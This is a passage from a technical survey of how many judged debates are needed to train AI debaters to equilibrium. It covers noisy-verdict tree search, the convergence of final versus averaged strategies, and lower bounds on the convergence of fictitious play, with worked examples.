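Low Nash regret does not imply a small exploitability gap. In the earlier bridge example with a gap of 0.3, where only Alice deviates from equilibrium, both debaters have zero Nash regret. These theorems are useful for a debater who must perform well during training, but they do not bound the number of debates needed to output an ε-equilibrium.

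| Result | What the learner sees | Assumption about the game | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiti and colleagues, sample complexity | Both moves, noisy payoff | Two choices each, unique mixed equilibrium | ε-equilibrium after about 1/ε² debates, with a game-dependent constant |
| Ito and colleagues, 2025 | Own noisy payoff; both players use Tsallis-INF | Unique pure equilibrium | Regret of order log T |
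| Abe and colleagues | Both moves, Gaussian noise; controls both players | Unique equilibrium | Cumulative gap of order √T, or log T if pure |
| Maiti and colleagues, Nash regret | Both moves, noisy payoff | Two choices each | Nash regret of order log² T |
| Zhang | Both moves, noisy payoff | Any finite matrix game | Nash regret of order log² T |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Own noisy payoff | Strict pure equilibrium | Nash regret of order log T |

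A debate with visible arguments violates the uniqueness assumption, even when one opening is clearly best. In the matrix form of such a debate, each row and column is a complete plan. If Alice opens on cost at equilibrium, Bob's reply to a safety opening is never used, so two of his plans that differ only in that reply earn the same against her. One of the gaps Δ′(j) is then zero, and the bound for Tsallis-INF becomes infinite. Ito and colleagues list extensive-form games as an open problem in their 2025 paper. Zhang's theorem allows such ties, but its constant depends in an unspecified way on the whole payoff table, and Alice alone has 10^111 plans.

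### Searching a tree with noisy verdicts

A method that works directly on the tree avoids this problem. Suppose a developer can make the debaters produce any transcript and have it judged, and wants to know Alice's best opening when both sides play well afterwards. *Maximin Action Identification* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Koolen, 2016) studied this choice for debates with one statement by each player, and *Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Best Arm Identification* (Kaufmann and Koolen, 2017) extended the work to trees of any depth. Best-arm identification means finding the best of several options from noisy samples. Here the options are the openings, but the developer can sample only complete transcripts.

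Each transcript gets a confidence interval for Alice's chance of winning. After N verdicts on that transcript, the interval is her observed win rate plus or minus √(β/(2N)), where β grows logarithmically with the number of transcripts and with 1/δ, and extremely slowly with N. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. It passes the intervals up the tree. Where Bob chooses, both ends of the interval are the lowest among his options. Where Alice chooses, both ends are the highest among hers. Suppose the intervals after the cost opening are 0.35 to 0.45 and 0.42 to 0.58, and those after the safety opening are 0.22 to 0.38 and 0.50 to 0.70. Cost then gets 0.35 to 0.45, and safety gets 0.22 to 0.38.
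2. It compares the leading opening with its strongest challenger. Cost leads, but safety could still be as good as 0.38, so the developer can't stop yet.
3. It picks whichever of the two has the wider interval, which is safety, and walks down the tree from there. At Bob's turns it follows the reply with the lowest lower end, and at Alice's turns the statement with the highest upper end.
4. The judge rules on the transcript it reaches, and the intervals along that path change. The algorithm stops when the two openings' intervals overlap by less than ε.

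If every transcript's interval contains its true win probability, then every position's interval contains its true value. The errors therefore do not build up as the intervals move up the tree.

### A worked example

Suppose a new judge changes Alice's chances of winning the bridge debate. If she argues cost, she wins 40% of the time against Bob's better rebuttal and 50% against the other. If she argues safety, the figures are 30% and 60%. Bob hears her opening and picks the better rebuttal, so arguing cost is worth 0.4 to Alice and arguing safety is worth 0.3.

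Call the four probabilities a = 0.4, b = 0.5, c = 0.3 and e = 0.6. For small δ, Garivier and colleagues bound the expected number of verdicts by about

8 · log(1/δ) · [2/(a − c)² + 1/(b − c)² + 1/max((a − c)², (e − c)²)].

The bracket is 200 + 25 + 11 = 236, and at δ = 0.1 the bound is about 4,350 verdicts. Garivier and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with these probabilities. The basic algorithm used 3,743 verdicts on average, and a version with tighter confidence tests used 721, though they did not prove a bound on that version's sample complexity.

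| Opening and rebuttal | Alice wins | Verdicts used by the version with tighter tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, better rebuttal | 40% | 321 |
| Cost, other rebuttal | 50% | 61 |
| Safety, better rebuttal | 30% | 326 |
| Safety, other rebuttal | 60% | 13 |

Nearly all the verdicts are on the two transcripts that decide the comparison, because once Bob has one strong rebuttal to the safety opening, his other rebuttal hardly matters. Not having to compare the two rebuttals saves the most verdicts when they are close in strength. With 35% in place of 60%, the same version used 801 verdicts, while a standard method that looks for the single worst transcript used 6,257, mostly to find out whether 30% or 35% was lower.

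A clearer winner would take far fewer samples to find. If the cost opening won 80% and 90% of the time and the safety opening 40% and 70%, the bound would fall from 4,350 to about 420. If the two openings differed by only one percentage point, the first term alone would be about 370,000.

A developer may instead have a fixed number of human verdicts to use. *ε-Good Action Identification in Fixed-Budget Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Li, Nguyen and Jun, 2026) gives the first proven guarantee for this setting, for trees in which each debater makes one statement. Its algorithm drops the transcripts that look easiest to settle and concentrates on the rest. Dropping them one at a time could remove Bob's best rebuttal to a bad opening and make that opening look strong, so in some cases the algorithm drops the whole opening. The probability of a wrong answer falls exponentially in the budget divided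 by a measure of difficulty. In the worked example, that measure is 200 verdicts. It does not become very large when several phrasings of the same honest argument are about equally good, because the algorithm only has to return one of them. The upper and lower bounds do not yet match.

### What remains exponential

For deeper trees, Kaufmann and Koolen's bound on the number of verdicts is, apart from smaller terms,

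8 · log(N/δ) · Σ 1/max(Δ(z)², Δ\*², ε²),

summed over all N transcripts z. Δ\* is the difference in value between the two best openings. Δ(z) is the largest change in value between consecutive positions on the way to z, so it is large if either debater makes a serious mistake along the way. Clear gaps replace 1/ε² with something much smaller for many transcripts, and the saving can be substantial. On 10,000 random trees with ten moves per turn and three statements in all, with ε = 0.01, the two versions of the algorithm needed about 142,000 verdicts on average. An earlier elimination method needed 2.25 million.

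But the sum still has one term for every transcript, and no term can be less than 1. With three statements per debater, there are a million transcripts, so even if every gap were as large as possible, the bound at δ = 0.1 would be about 1.3 × 10^8 verdicts.

The true requirement may be much lower. For trees with one statement per debater, Kaufmann and Koolen showed that an optimal method would spend almost no verdicts on Bob's weaker replies to Alice's losing openings, but they did not know how this pattern continues in deeper trees. The number of transcripts needed for a proof gives a lower bound. Proving that one opening is good takes 1,000 transcripts, as it does with a noiseless judge. Proving that another opening is bad takes 100, because the proof needs only one good reply at each of Bob's turns but must cover all of Alice's later statements. With nine other openings, the total is 1,900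 transcripts. At a gap of 0.2, each transcript needs about 25 verdicts, which makes about 47,500 verdicts altogether. With four statements per debater, the total is about 475,000 verdicts.

That count assumes the developer already knows where to look. Having to search makes the problem much harder, even with a noiseless judge. Every transcript then has a win probability of 0 or 1, so the gaps are as large as possible, but the worst-case count on binary trees still grows like N^0.753. With hidden arguments, the count grows with the number of lines. The 50,000 debates needed for a pure equilibrium with gaps of 0.2 become 500,000 when each debater makes one more statement.

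The gaps may also shrink as debates get longer. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate with three levels, honest Alice's guaranteed payoff was 1/256. If her advantage over a dishonest strategy were no larger than that, 1/Δ² would be at least 65,000 for each comparison.

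## Whether the final strategies converge, or only their average

Most of the episode counts for large game trees in the earlier sections apply to average policies. A training run that stops after a million debates leaves one set of network weights, the last iterate. The last iterate can be much further from equilibrium than the average, and learners who see only their own moves and the verdicts need more debates to bring it close. In games where each player makes one choice, learners who also see the opponent's arguments don't need these extra debates.

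### Averaging neural networks

A tabular learner can easily keep a running average of its strategies. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, point out that nobody has a clear way to do this for neural network policies. Averaging the weights gives a different policy from averaging the strategies. Suppose a network has a single weight w and argues cost with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 10 it almost always argues cost, and at w = −4 it does so 2% of the time. The average of the two policies argues cost 51% of the time, but the average weight is 3, which gives 95%.

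A developer could instead save the model after every update and draw one saved version at random before each debate. Because payoffs are linear in the sequence form, this mixture wins exactly as often as the average policy. The developer has to store every version, and the mixture is safe only if the opponent doesn't know which version is playing. If half of Alice's versions always argue cost and half always argue safety, and Bob can identify the version, he can hold her to a 20% win rate in the bridge debate.

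Results on last iterates usually bound the exploitability gap in every round of training. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that a bound for the final round alone would be too easy to achieve, because any low-regret learner could train for T − 1 rounds and then play its average strategy in round T. A developer who can compute the average may be satisfied with this, in which case the earlier episode counts still apply. The slower rates below matter when the average cannot be computed, or when the debates played during training also have to be good.

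### Cycling in matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The bridge debate with simultaneous statements is a noisy version of this game, since Bob wants his rebuttal to match Alice's argument.

Suppose both debaters use Hedge with a learning rate of 0.1 and full feedback, so there is no noise. Alice starts by arguing cost 60% of the time, and Bob splits his rebuttals evenly. Their strategies then follow the cycle described in the first section.

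| Updates so far | Alice argues cost | Bob rebuts cost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 0.060 |
| 53 | 50% | 60% | 0.061 |
| 106 | 40% | 50% | 0.063 |
| 159 | 50% | 39% | 0.064 |
| 212 | 61% | 50% | 0.066 |

Let a be the logarithm of Alice's odds of arguing cost and b the logarithm of Bob's odds of rebutting it. Near the even split, one update changes a by −0.03b and b by 0.03a. Each update therefore moves the point (a, b) at right angles to the line joining it to the equilibrium, which takes it slightly further away. Over a full lap around the equilibrium, the distance grows by about 10%. A smaller learning rate slows this growth but doesn't reverse it.

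The best bounds for average policies come from two families of algorithms, mirror descent and follow-the-regularised-leader. Cai and colleagues note that the strategies these algorithms produce can cycle or even become chaotic in simple zero-sum games.

One remedy is to give each debater a small bonus for unpredictability, equal to τ times the entropy of its strategy. In the example, this multiplies a and b by an extra factor of 1 − 0.1τ at every update. With τ = 0.01, the swing shrinks by about 11% per lap. The bonus doesn't move the equilibrium here, because the even split is already as unpredictable as possible. In most games it does, so τ has to fall during training. With full feedback, the last iterate need not converge slowly. Cai and colleagues reach a gap of order (log n)/t after t rounds, where n is the number of options per player.

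### From t^(−1/8) to t^(−1/5)

*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) gave the first last-iterate rates for learners who see only their own choices and noisy payoffs. For matrix games, its algorithm combines implicit exploration with an entropy bonus that shrinks like t^(−1/8), and keeps every action's probability above a slowly falling floor. The duality gap shrinks like t^(−1/8) with high probability, or like t^(−1/6) in expectation with other settings. The game with the bonus has a single equilibrium, which moves as the bonus shrinks, and the learners have to follow it using noisy estimates.

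The 2025 paper by Cai, Luo and colleagues improved the high-probability rate to t^(−1/5) with a different method. Each debater runs an ordinary learner internally but plays the running average of that learner's strategies, so the average becomes the last iterate. Alice's internal learner needs estimates of how her arguments would do against Bob's latest internal strategy, but Bob plays only his average. She can recover these estimates by subtraction. If Bob's average rebuts cost 50% of the time after nine phases and 53% after ten, his tenth internal strategy must have rebutted cost 10 × 53% − 9 × 50% = 80% of the time. Alice doesn't see these percentages, but payoffs are linear in Bob's strategy, so the same subtraction works on her estimated payoffs. It also multiplies the estimation errors by roughly the number of phases, so later phases must be much longer.

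*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to any closed, bounded, convex set of strategies. Phase t lasts about t³ rounds, so the first t phases take about t⁴ rounds and bring the gap down to about 1/t. Sequence-form strategies form such a set, but after each round the players learn the expected payoff of their mixed strategies, which is much more information than a verdict. In a debate, the judge would have to report Alice's overall chance of beating Bob, which takes many verdicts to estimate.

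### Why the last iterate is slower

When players don't see each other's moves, no algorithm can guarantee a last-iterate gap that shrinks faster than t^(−1/4) with high probability, or faster than t^(−1/3) in expectation. The lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues uses a game very similar to the bridge debate. Alice loses two thirds of the time when Bob's rebuttal fits her argument and one third when it doesn't. If she argues cost, these probabilities become 2/3 − ε and 1/3 + ε, where ε is small and Alice doesn't know whether it is positive or negative. At ε = 0.05 she should argue cost 59% of the time, and at ε = −0.05 only 43%.

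Bob's best strategy is the even split in both cases. Against it, both of Alice's arguments lose exactly half the time, so she learns nothing about ε. If Bob rebuts cost with probability 1/2 + δ, her cost argument loses with probability

1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε.

Changing the sign of ε changes this by 4δε. If ε and δ are both 0.01, the change is 0.0004, which takes about six million debates to detect. If Bob always rebutted cost (δ = 1/2), the change would be 0.02, and a few thousand debates would be enough. Alice therefore needs more debates to learn her best strategy the closer Bob is to his, and she can't learn it at all if he plays his exactly.

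If the gap must stay below f in every round, Bob's δ can be at most of order f, and Alice has to detect an ε of order f. This takes on the order of 1/(δε)² = 1/f⁴ debates, so f can't shrink faster than t^(−1/4). If the gap only has to stay below f in expectation, Bob can play the even split in most debates and always rebut cost in a fraction f of them. Alice needs about 1/f² of those informative debates, or 1/f³ debates in all, so f can shrink as t^(−1/3). The formal version of the t^(−1/4) result bounds the root mean square of the gap.

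The argument depends on an equilibrium strategy that makes the opponent's options equally good. When the equilibrium is a single pair of moves and every other choice does worse, Alice can keep learning while Bob plays well. Hait and colleagues note that a 2025 paper by Ito and colleagues gives a last-iterate rate of t^(−1/2) for games with a unique pure equilibrium, though the constants in that rate depend on the game and can be arbitrarily large.

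Fiegel and colleagues also gave an algorithm that reaches the limit in expectation. In debate t, with probability t^(−1/3), both players take one step of a standard low-regret algorithm. Otherwise, both play that algorithm's current average. Over a million debates, the players learn from about 15,000. The other 985,000 only keep the gap small in every round of training, and Fiegel and colleagues concede that they have no practical use. A developer who wanted only the final pair of strategies could run the 15,000 alone. The method also needs a shared random seed, so that both players explore at the same time, and it still requires the average that last-iterate methods are supposed to avoid.

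Their other algorithm needs neither a seed nor an average, but the developer has to fix the number of debates T in advance. It uses an entropy bonus and plain importance weighting. In a matrix game with A and B moves, the root mean square of the final gap is at most

3√2 · ((A + B)/T)^(1/4) · √log(AB).

For the running example with hidden arguments and three statements each, A = B = 1,000, and a gap of 0.1 requires about 1.2 × 10^12 debates. That is roughly 2,700 times as many as Balanced FTRL's guarantee requires for an average policy.

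### The log-barrier algorithm

The log-barrier method that Fiegel and colleagues published in April 2026 was the first to attain a rate of t^(−1/4) with high probability at every round, without a shared seed or a fixed number of debates. Its penalty keeps one surprising verdict from changing a rare argument's probability by much. A stabilising term also subtracts τₜ/p from the estimated loss of an argument played with probability p, which raises the probability of rare arguments.

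The learning rate shrinks like t^(−3/4) and τₜ like t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor. Earlier proofs tracked the distance between the players' strategies and the equilibrium of the modified game, which moves whenever τₜ changes. The 2026 proof tracks the combined push on the strategies from the payoffs and the barrier, which would be zero at that equilibrium. Each round shrinks the square of this push by a fraction of about 1/t, the product of the learning rate and τₜ, while noise adds about t^(−3/2), the square of the learning rate. These effects balance when the squared push is of order t^(−1/2), so the push is of order t^(−1/4).

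The same argument works for extensive-form games with perfect recall if the barrier is applied to the sequence form. Let K be the total number of information-set actions of both players. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap at every round t is at most

2Kτ · log((t + T₀)/δ) · (t + T₀)^(−1/4),

where τ and T₀ are settings of the algorithm. The factor K comes from the barrier. An argument that is worse than the best by Δ keeps a probability of just under τₜ/Δ, so playing it costs about τₜ however bad it is. In a matrix game with K moves, these costs add up to about Kτₜ.

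Getting the bound below ε therefore takes more than (K/ε)⁴ episodes, because the proof also requires a large τ. For the running example at ε = 0.1, (K/ε)⁴ is about 2.4 × 10^17 with hidden arguments and 1.5 × 10^28 with visible ones. The best rates for average policies give 2.2 × 10^5 and 1.1 × 10^8 episodes, respectively. The number of episodes actually needed could be far lower than the bound. Fiegel and colleagues had already listed the best possible dependence on the number of actions as an open question.

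The 2026 paper doesn't compute the constants, which it describes as probably high in theory but reasonable in practice. In *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, Zhang (2026) worked through the proof for matrix games with d moves per player and found that suitable settings make τ grow in proportion to d. The gap bound is then of order d² · t^(−1/4), so reaching a gap of ε takes on the order of d⁸/ε⁴ rounds.

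The log-barrier update is also slow to compute in large trees. An IXOMD update takes about 30 steps per debater in the running example, but the log-barrier update changes the whole tree, which means changing over a million probabilities after every debate when arguments are visible. Whether it can be computed faster is another open question in the paper.

### Seeing the opponent's arguments

The slow rates all assume that Alice doesn't know what Bob said. In the lower-bound game, her cost argument loses with probability 2/3 − ε against one of Bob's rebuttals and 1/3 + ε against the other, so it loses half the time when he uses them equally often. If she knows which rebuttal Bob used in each debate, she can estimate the two probabilities separately. About 1/ε² debates are then enough, however close Bob stays to his best strategy.

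This doesn't immediately give a good last iterate, because the debaters must still try bad arguments. If each debater explores a fraction β of the time, they try a given pair of neglected arguments together in only about β²/d² of debates. Hait and colleagues show that this simple method has a gap of order √d · t^(−1/4). Eliminating moves that look bad also fails. In their three-by-three example, one pair of moves has a gap of 2ε, and the only way to measure ε is to play pairs whose gap is above 1.

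Their own algorithm divides training into epochs, each twice as long as the one before. The debaters keep their strategies fixed during an epoch and record the average payoff for each pair of moves. When the epoch ends, they use these averages as an estimated payoff table, add a log barrier for each player, and compute the equilibrium of the resulting game. They play that equilibrium in the next epoch. The barrier makes each player explore a move more when it looks better. With high probability, the gap at every round t is of order d²/√t, up to logarithmic factors.

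In experiments on two simulated security games, with 61 × 21 and 39 × 35 moves, this algorithm had a smaller gap than five alternatives over ten million rounds. These included both methods of Cai and colleagues and the log-barrier method without observed moves. For most of the algorithms, the measured slope agreed with the theoretical exponent.

Zhang improved the bound to order √(d/t), which is the best possible in both d and t, apart from logarithms. The algorithm works in phases, each starting from a pair of strategies with a gap of at most e. Two internal learners train against each other, and the players gradually mix the learners' strategies into the starting pair. The gap stays below 1.25e throughout the phase and ends below e/2. The internal learners need payoffs against each other, but the verdicts come from the mixed pair. Each learner sees the opponent's move, so it can correct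 for this by reweighting the verdict according to how much more often the opponent's internal learner would have made that move than the mixed strategy would.

The table converts these rates into rounds. The columns for gaps of 0.1 and 0.01 use only the exponent. The last column adds the dependence on d for the running example with hidden arguments, where d = 1,000, but still leaves out constants and logarithms.

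| Result for matrix games | Sees opponent's moves? | Rate | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.01 | Gap 0.1, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2023, high probability | No | t^(−1/8) | 10^8 | 10^16 | 10^20 |
| Cai and colleagues, 2023, in expectation | No | t^(−1/6) | 10^6 | 10^12 | 10^15 |
| Cai and colleagues, 2025 | No | t^(−1/5) | 10^5 | 10^10 | 10^8 |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026, log barrier | No | t^(−1/4) | 10^4 | 10^8 | 10^28 |
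| Fiegel and colleagues, 2025, limit in expectation | No | t^(−1/3) | 10^3 | 10^6 | – |
| Hait and colleagues | Yes | t^(−1/2) | 10^2 | 10^4 | 10^14 |
| Zhang | Yes | t^(−1/2) | 10^2 | 10^4 | 10^5 |

At this size, the exponent alone doesn't reliably show which method needs fewer debates. The log-barrier method has a better exponent than the 2025 method of Cai and colleagues, but with d = 1,000 its known guarantee is better only for gaps below about 10^(−21). Constants also matter. With the settings in Zhang's proof and 95% confidence, a gap of 0.1 takes more than 10^11 debates, compared with 4.5 × 10^8 for Balanced FTRL's average policy.

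A developer who runs self-play has a record of both sides' arguments, so the t^(−1/4) limit need not apply to debate. Even when the debaters speak without hearing each other, the developer can show them the full transcript after the verdict. Zhang's theorem then covers the hidden version of the running example, with each of the 1,000 lines as one move. The theorem doesn't help with the visible version, because each move in that matrix game is a complete plan and Alice has 10^111 of them.

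### Longer debates with visible arguments

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) gives the strongest last-iterate result for sequential games in which both players see the current position. It covers Markov games, in which the players move from one position to another and later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The players see their own payoffs but not each other's moves. The gap shrinks like t^(−1/4) at every round t, whereas the 2023 method of Cai and colleagues had a rate slightly slower than t^(−1/9) under the same assumptions.

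One of those assumptions rules out ordinary debate. Whatever strategies the players use, the expected time to get from any position to any other must stay below some limit L. If Alice never argues safety, the debate never reaches the positions that follow a safety argument, so no such limit exists. A developer could make the assumption hold by replacing 10% of all statements with random ones. With ten arguments per turn, each argument would then have at least a 1% chance of being made. But reaching one particular position before Bob's third statement requires five specific statements in a row, which could take 10^10 debates. The number of rounds in Zhang's bound grows in proportion to L.

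The log-barrier theorem for extensive-form games doesn't need this assumption, but its algorithm doesn't use the opponent's moves. Both results that Zhang cites for faster rates with observed moves are about matrix games. It therefore appears to be open whether a last-iterate rate of t^(−1/2), with a reasonable dependence on tree size, is achievable in sequential games. The known lower bound doesn't rule this out, because its proof assumes that Alice never sees Bob's moves.

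For Markov games in which some positions may be hard to reach, Cai and colleagues proved a weaker property called path convergence, at a rate of t^(−1/10). Path convergence averages the players' errors over the positions they visited and assumes perfect play from the next move on. Forgetting how to refute a lie that nobody currently tells would therefore not increase a debater's measured error, although Irving and colleagues worried about that kind of forgetting.

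Picking a saved model at random may be more useful to a developer. Hait and colleagues point to earlier algorithms, by Qiaomin Xie and colleagues and by Yu Bai and Chi Jin, that use the opponent's observed moves and keep the total gap over t rounds to order √t. A pair of strategies from a randomly chosen round then has an expected gap of order t^(−1/2). Cai and colleagues list both algorithms among the methods that work for general Markov games. The two players have to coordinate their updates, which is no obstacle when one developer trains both. Even late in training, these algorithms occasionally play a bad strategy to explore, so the last model could be a bad one.

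## Games on which fictitious play is slow

Irving and colleagues mentioned training debaters against a pool of earlier opponents as a way to break cycles. Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, extends the pool to everything the opponent has played. In every round, each player finds a best response to the average of the opponent's past play, plays it, and adds it to their own average. The method has no learning rate to tune. For decades, many researchers expected it to converge about as fast as low-regret methods, but researchers have since constructed a series of games on which it is far slower.

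The rates below are in rounds of fictitious play, not episodes, and one round can take far more than one episode, as with counterfactual regret minimisation. In the running example with hidden arguments, finding an exact best response can require knowing the judge's true win rate for each of the million transcripts.

### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

In rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A move's score is the total it would have earned against all the opponent's past moves. Each player picks the move with the highest score, breaking ties in favor of rock, then paper. Both players start with the same information and follow the same rule, so they make the same move in every round.

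| Round | Both play | Scores afterwards (rock, paper, scissors) | Gap of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 0, 1, −1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Paper | −1, 1, 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Paper | −2, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Paper | −3, 1, 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Scissors | −2, 0, 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Scissors | −1, −1, 2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Scissors | 0, −2, 2 | 0.57 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1, −3, 2 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Scissors | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |

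Both players then play rock for seven rounds and paper for nine. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) shows that each later run is also two rounds longer than the one before. A move's score stays the same while both players use it, and the run ends when the next move's score overtakes it, which takes longer the further behind that score starts.

The gap times the number of rounds equals the players' summed regret, which in this game is twice the top score. After 9k² rounds the top score is 2k, so the gap after t rounds is about 4/(3√t). Each further point of regret takes a number of rounds proportional to the regret so far, so regret grows like √t.

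Fictitious play has no such guarantee against an arbitrary opponent. In the simultaneous bridge debate, if Bob knows that Alice uses it, he can predict her next argument and always rebut it, so she wins only 20% of debates. At least one of her two arguments receives no more than half of his rebuttals, and she would have won at least 50% of debates by always using that one. Her regret therefore averages at least 0.3 per debate, and any proof that fictitious play converges has to use the fact that both players follow it.

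### Robinson's theorem and Karlin's conjecture

Julia Robinson gave such a proof in 1951. In every finite zero-sum game, the exploitability gap of the averages goes to zero, however the players break ties. Her argument works by induction, removing one row or column of the payoff table at a time. For a table with m rows and n columns, it implies a gap of order

t^(−1/(m + n − 2)).

In the running example with hidden arguments, each debater has 1,000 plans, so the exponent is 1/1998. Halving the gap that the bound guarantees takes 2^1998 times as many rounds, and 2^1998 has 602 digits. Brandt, Fischer and Harrenstein (2013) point out in *On the Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play* that the bound also hides a factor of a · 2^(m+n), where a is the largest payoff. With that factor included, the number of rounds that guarantees a gap of 0.1 has about 1.2 million digits.

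In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at rate t^(−1/2) in every zero-sum game. Low-regret methods achieve this rate, and a continuous-time version of fictitious play converges faster, at rate 1/t. No faster rate than Karlin's could hold for fictitious play in every game, because it converges no faster than t^(−1/2) in matching pennies.

Karlin's conjecture concerns the gap, which can shrink even before either player has used an equilibrium move. Brandt and colleagues constructed a game with three moves in which the third is the only equilibrium move and is better than the second by only ε. With ε = 2^(−20), both players use the second move for about a million rounds before they try the third. The gap still falls like 2/t during this time, because players lose so little by using the second move instead of the third.

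The averages may also never converge to a single strategy. Suppose Bob has a third rebuttal in the bridge debate, a general one that holds Alice to 35% whatever she argues. At equilibrium, Bob always uses it, and Alice can argue cost anywhere between 25% and 75% of the time. A theorem in Moon (2026), *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, covers this game. If Alice starts without prior beliefs, her average approaches the range from 25% to 75% but never converges to a single value, under any tie-breaking rule. Different training runs, or different stages of one run, could therefore produce debaters who argue differently even though all are close to equilibrium.

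### Slow convergence through ties

*A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) gave the first counterexample to Karlin's conjecture. Its game extends matching pennies to n options, and the row player earns 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. If the players break ties in the worst way, the gap shrinks only like t^(−1/n).

With three topics, the game resembles a debate in which Alice can argue cost, safety or traffic, and Bob wants to rebut the same topic. In fictitious play, Bob rebuts the topic Alice has argued most often, and Alice argues the topic Bob has rebutted least often. Suppose Bob has rebutted all three equally often, while Alice has argued traffic most.

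1. Bob keeps rebutting traffic. Alice argues cost and safety until she has used all three topics equally often.
2. Bob now has a surplus of traffic rebuttals, so Alice avoids traffic. On cost and safety, the two debaters are level, and they play the two-topic game as if from the beginning.
3. They continue until Bob's rebuttals of cost and safety catch up with his rebuttals of traffic. All three are then equal again, and the process repeats.

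The restart in step 2 causes the slowdown, because the two-topic game builds up regret fastest in its early rounds. If the summed regret so far is D, one repetition lasts about D rounds and adds about √D. In the ordinary two-topic game with the same summed regret, another D rounds add only a constant. The summed regret with three topics therefore grows like t^(2/3), and the gap shrinks like t^(−1/3). Each further topic adds another layer of restarts.

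Fictitious play is slow on this game only because an adversary who sees the whole history breaks each tie. Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations with random tie-breaking were consistent with Karlin's rate of t^(−1/2). In *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved that breaking ties by a fixed order of preference gives this rate in the same game, and in any game where matching choices have positive payoffs and all other pairs of choices have a payoff of zero. Debaters who estimate win rates from noisy verdicts would rarely face exact ties.

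### Slow convergence without ties

On Wang's 2025 game, the gap of fictitious play shrinks only like t^(−1/3), even though there are no ties after the first round. Each player has ten moves, nine of which form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, with small payoffs between moves from different copies. The tenth move only sets the starting scores, and both players use it once, in the first round.

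While the players use the first copy, the scores in the second slowly rise and those in the third fall. When the second copy's scores overtake the first's, the players switch to the second copy, and later to the third and back to the first. Wang chose the payoffs between copies so that each new phase starts from the scores of an earlier stage of rock-paper-scissors. For large k, phase k covers roughly rounds 36k² to 144k² of the ordinary game, and the next phase starts near round 36(k + 1)². Phase k therefore lasts on the order of k² rounds and adds regret of order k. After k phases, on the order of k³ rounds have passed and the total regret is of order k².

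In simulation, the gap after t rounds was about 0.36 · t^(−1/3). By that formula, reaching a gap of 0.001 takes about 47 million rounds, compared with 1.8 million in plain rock-paper-scissors. Halving the gap takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many in plain rock-paper-scissors.

*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) shows that no single rate t^(−c) with c > 0 holds for every game. For every whole number k ≥ 2, it constructs a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves per player in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). Both players begin with a prescribed setup move, and every later best response is unique. ChatGPT and Gemini models helped develop the construction, and the proof is formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

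| Moves per player | Rate | Halving the gap multiplies the rounds by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | t^(−1/2) | 4 |
| 11 | t^(−1/3) | 8 |
| 20 | t^(−1/4) | 16 |
| 44 | t^(−1/6) | 64 |
| 76 | t^(−1/8) | 256 |

### How the recursion works

The construction starts from rock-paper-scissors and divides play into phases. Phase q has one run of each move, lasting 3q + 5, 3q + 6 and 3q + 7 rounds, and raises the top score by one. Later phases take longer but raise the score by the same amount, so play has to keep returning to earlier phases to accumulate regret quickly.

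The 11-move game does this with a longer outer phase. Ignoring a fixed scale factor, outer phase q consists of rock-paper-scissors phases q to 2q − 1. For example, outer phase 10 covers phases 10 to 19. Phase 20 would normally come next, but the extra moves restore the score differences from the start of phase 11, with all three scores higher. Best responses depend only on these differences, so play resumes from phase 11, while the regret from phases 11 to 19 remains.

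The payoffs are fixed before play begins, so they have to bring about each restart at the right time. Two kinds of extra move make this happen:

- **An endpoint move.** Its payoffs copy those of a leading rock-paper-scissors move, plus a term that keeps count of the phases still to come. Its score stays below the top until the last phase is over, then overtakes, and both players use it once.
- **Reset moves.** The endpoint move brings the first reset move to the top. An early group of reset moves lowers all the old scores, which keeps the old moves out of play. A late group then raises these scores to the pattern that the next outer phase needs.

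The difficulty comes from the game being zero-sum. The same payoffs determine how reset moves change the rock-paper-scissors scores and, with the opposite sign, how rock-paper-scissors moves change the reset scores. These payoffs must therefore restore the old scores during each reset and also keep the reset moves out of play until the next reset, for every outer phase from some point on.

An outer phase lasts on the order of q² rounds, including the reset, and raises the top score by about q. After q outer phases, the time is of order q³ and the regret of order q², so the gap is of order 1/q, or t^(−1/3). The whole 11-move game, except its setup move, can then replace rock-paper-scissors in a larger game. Each repetition raises the power of q by one for both time and regret, so the gap at phase q is still of order 1/q, but reaching that phase takes longer. Wang's design uses three copies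 of the smaller game, so repeating it would make the number of moves grow exponentially. The 2026 construction uses only one copy and adds 2k + 3 moves to go from t^(−1/k) to t^(−1/(k+1)).

### How much the slow games matter for debate

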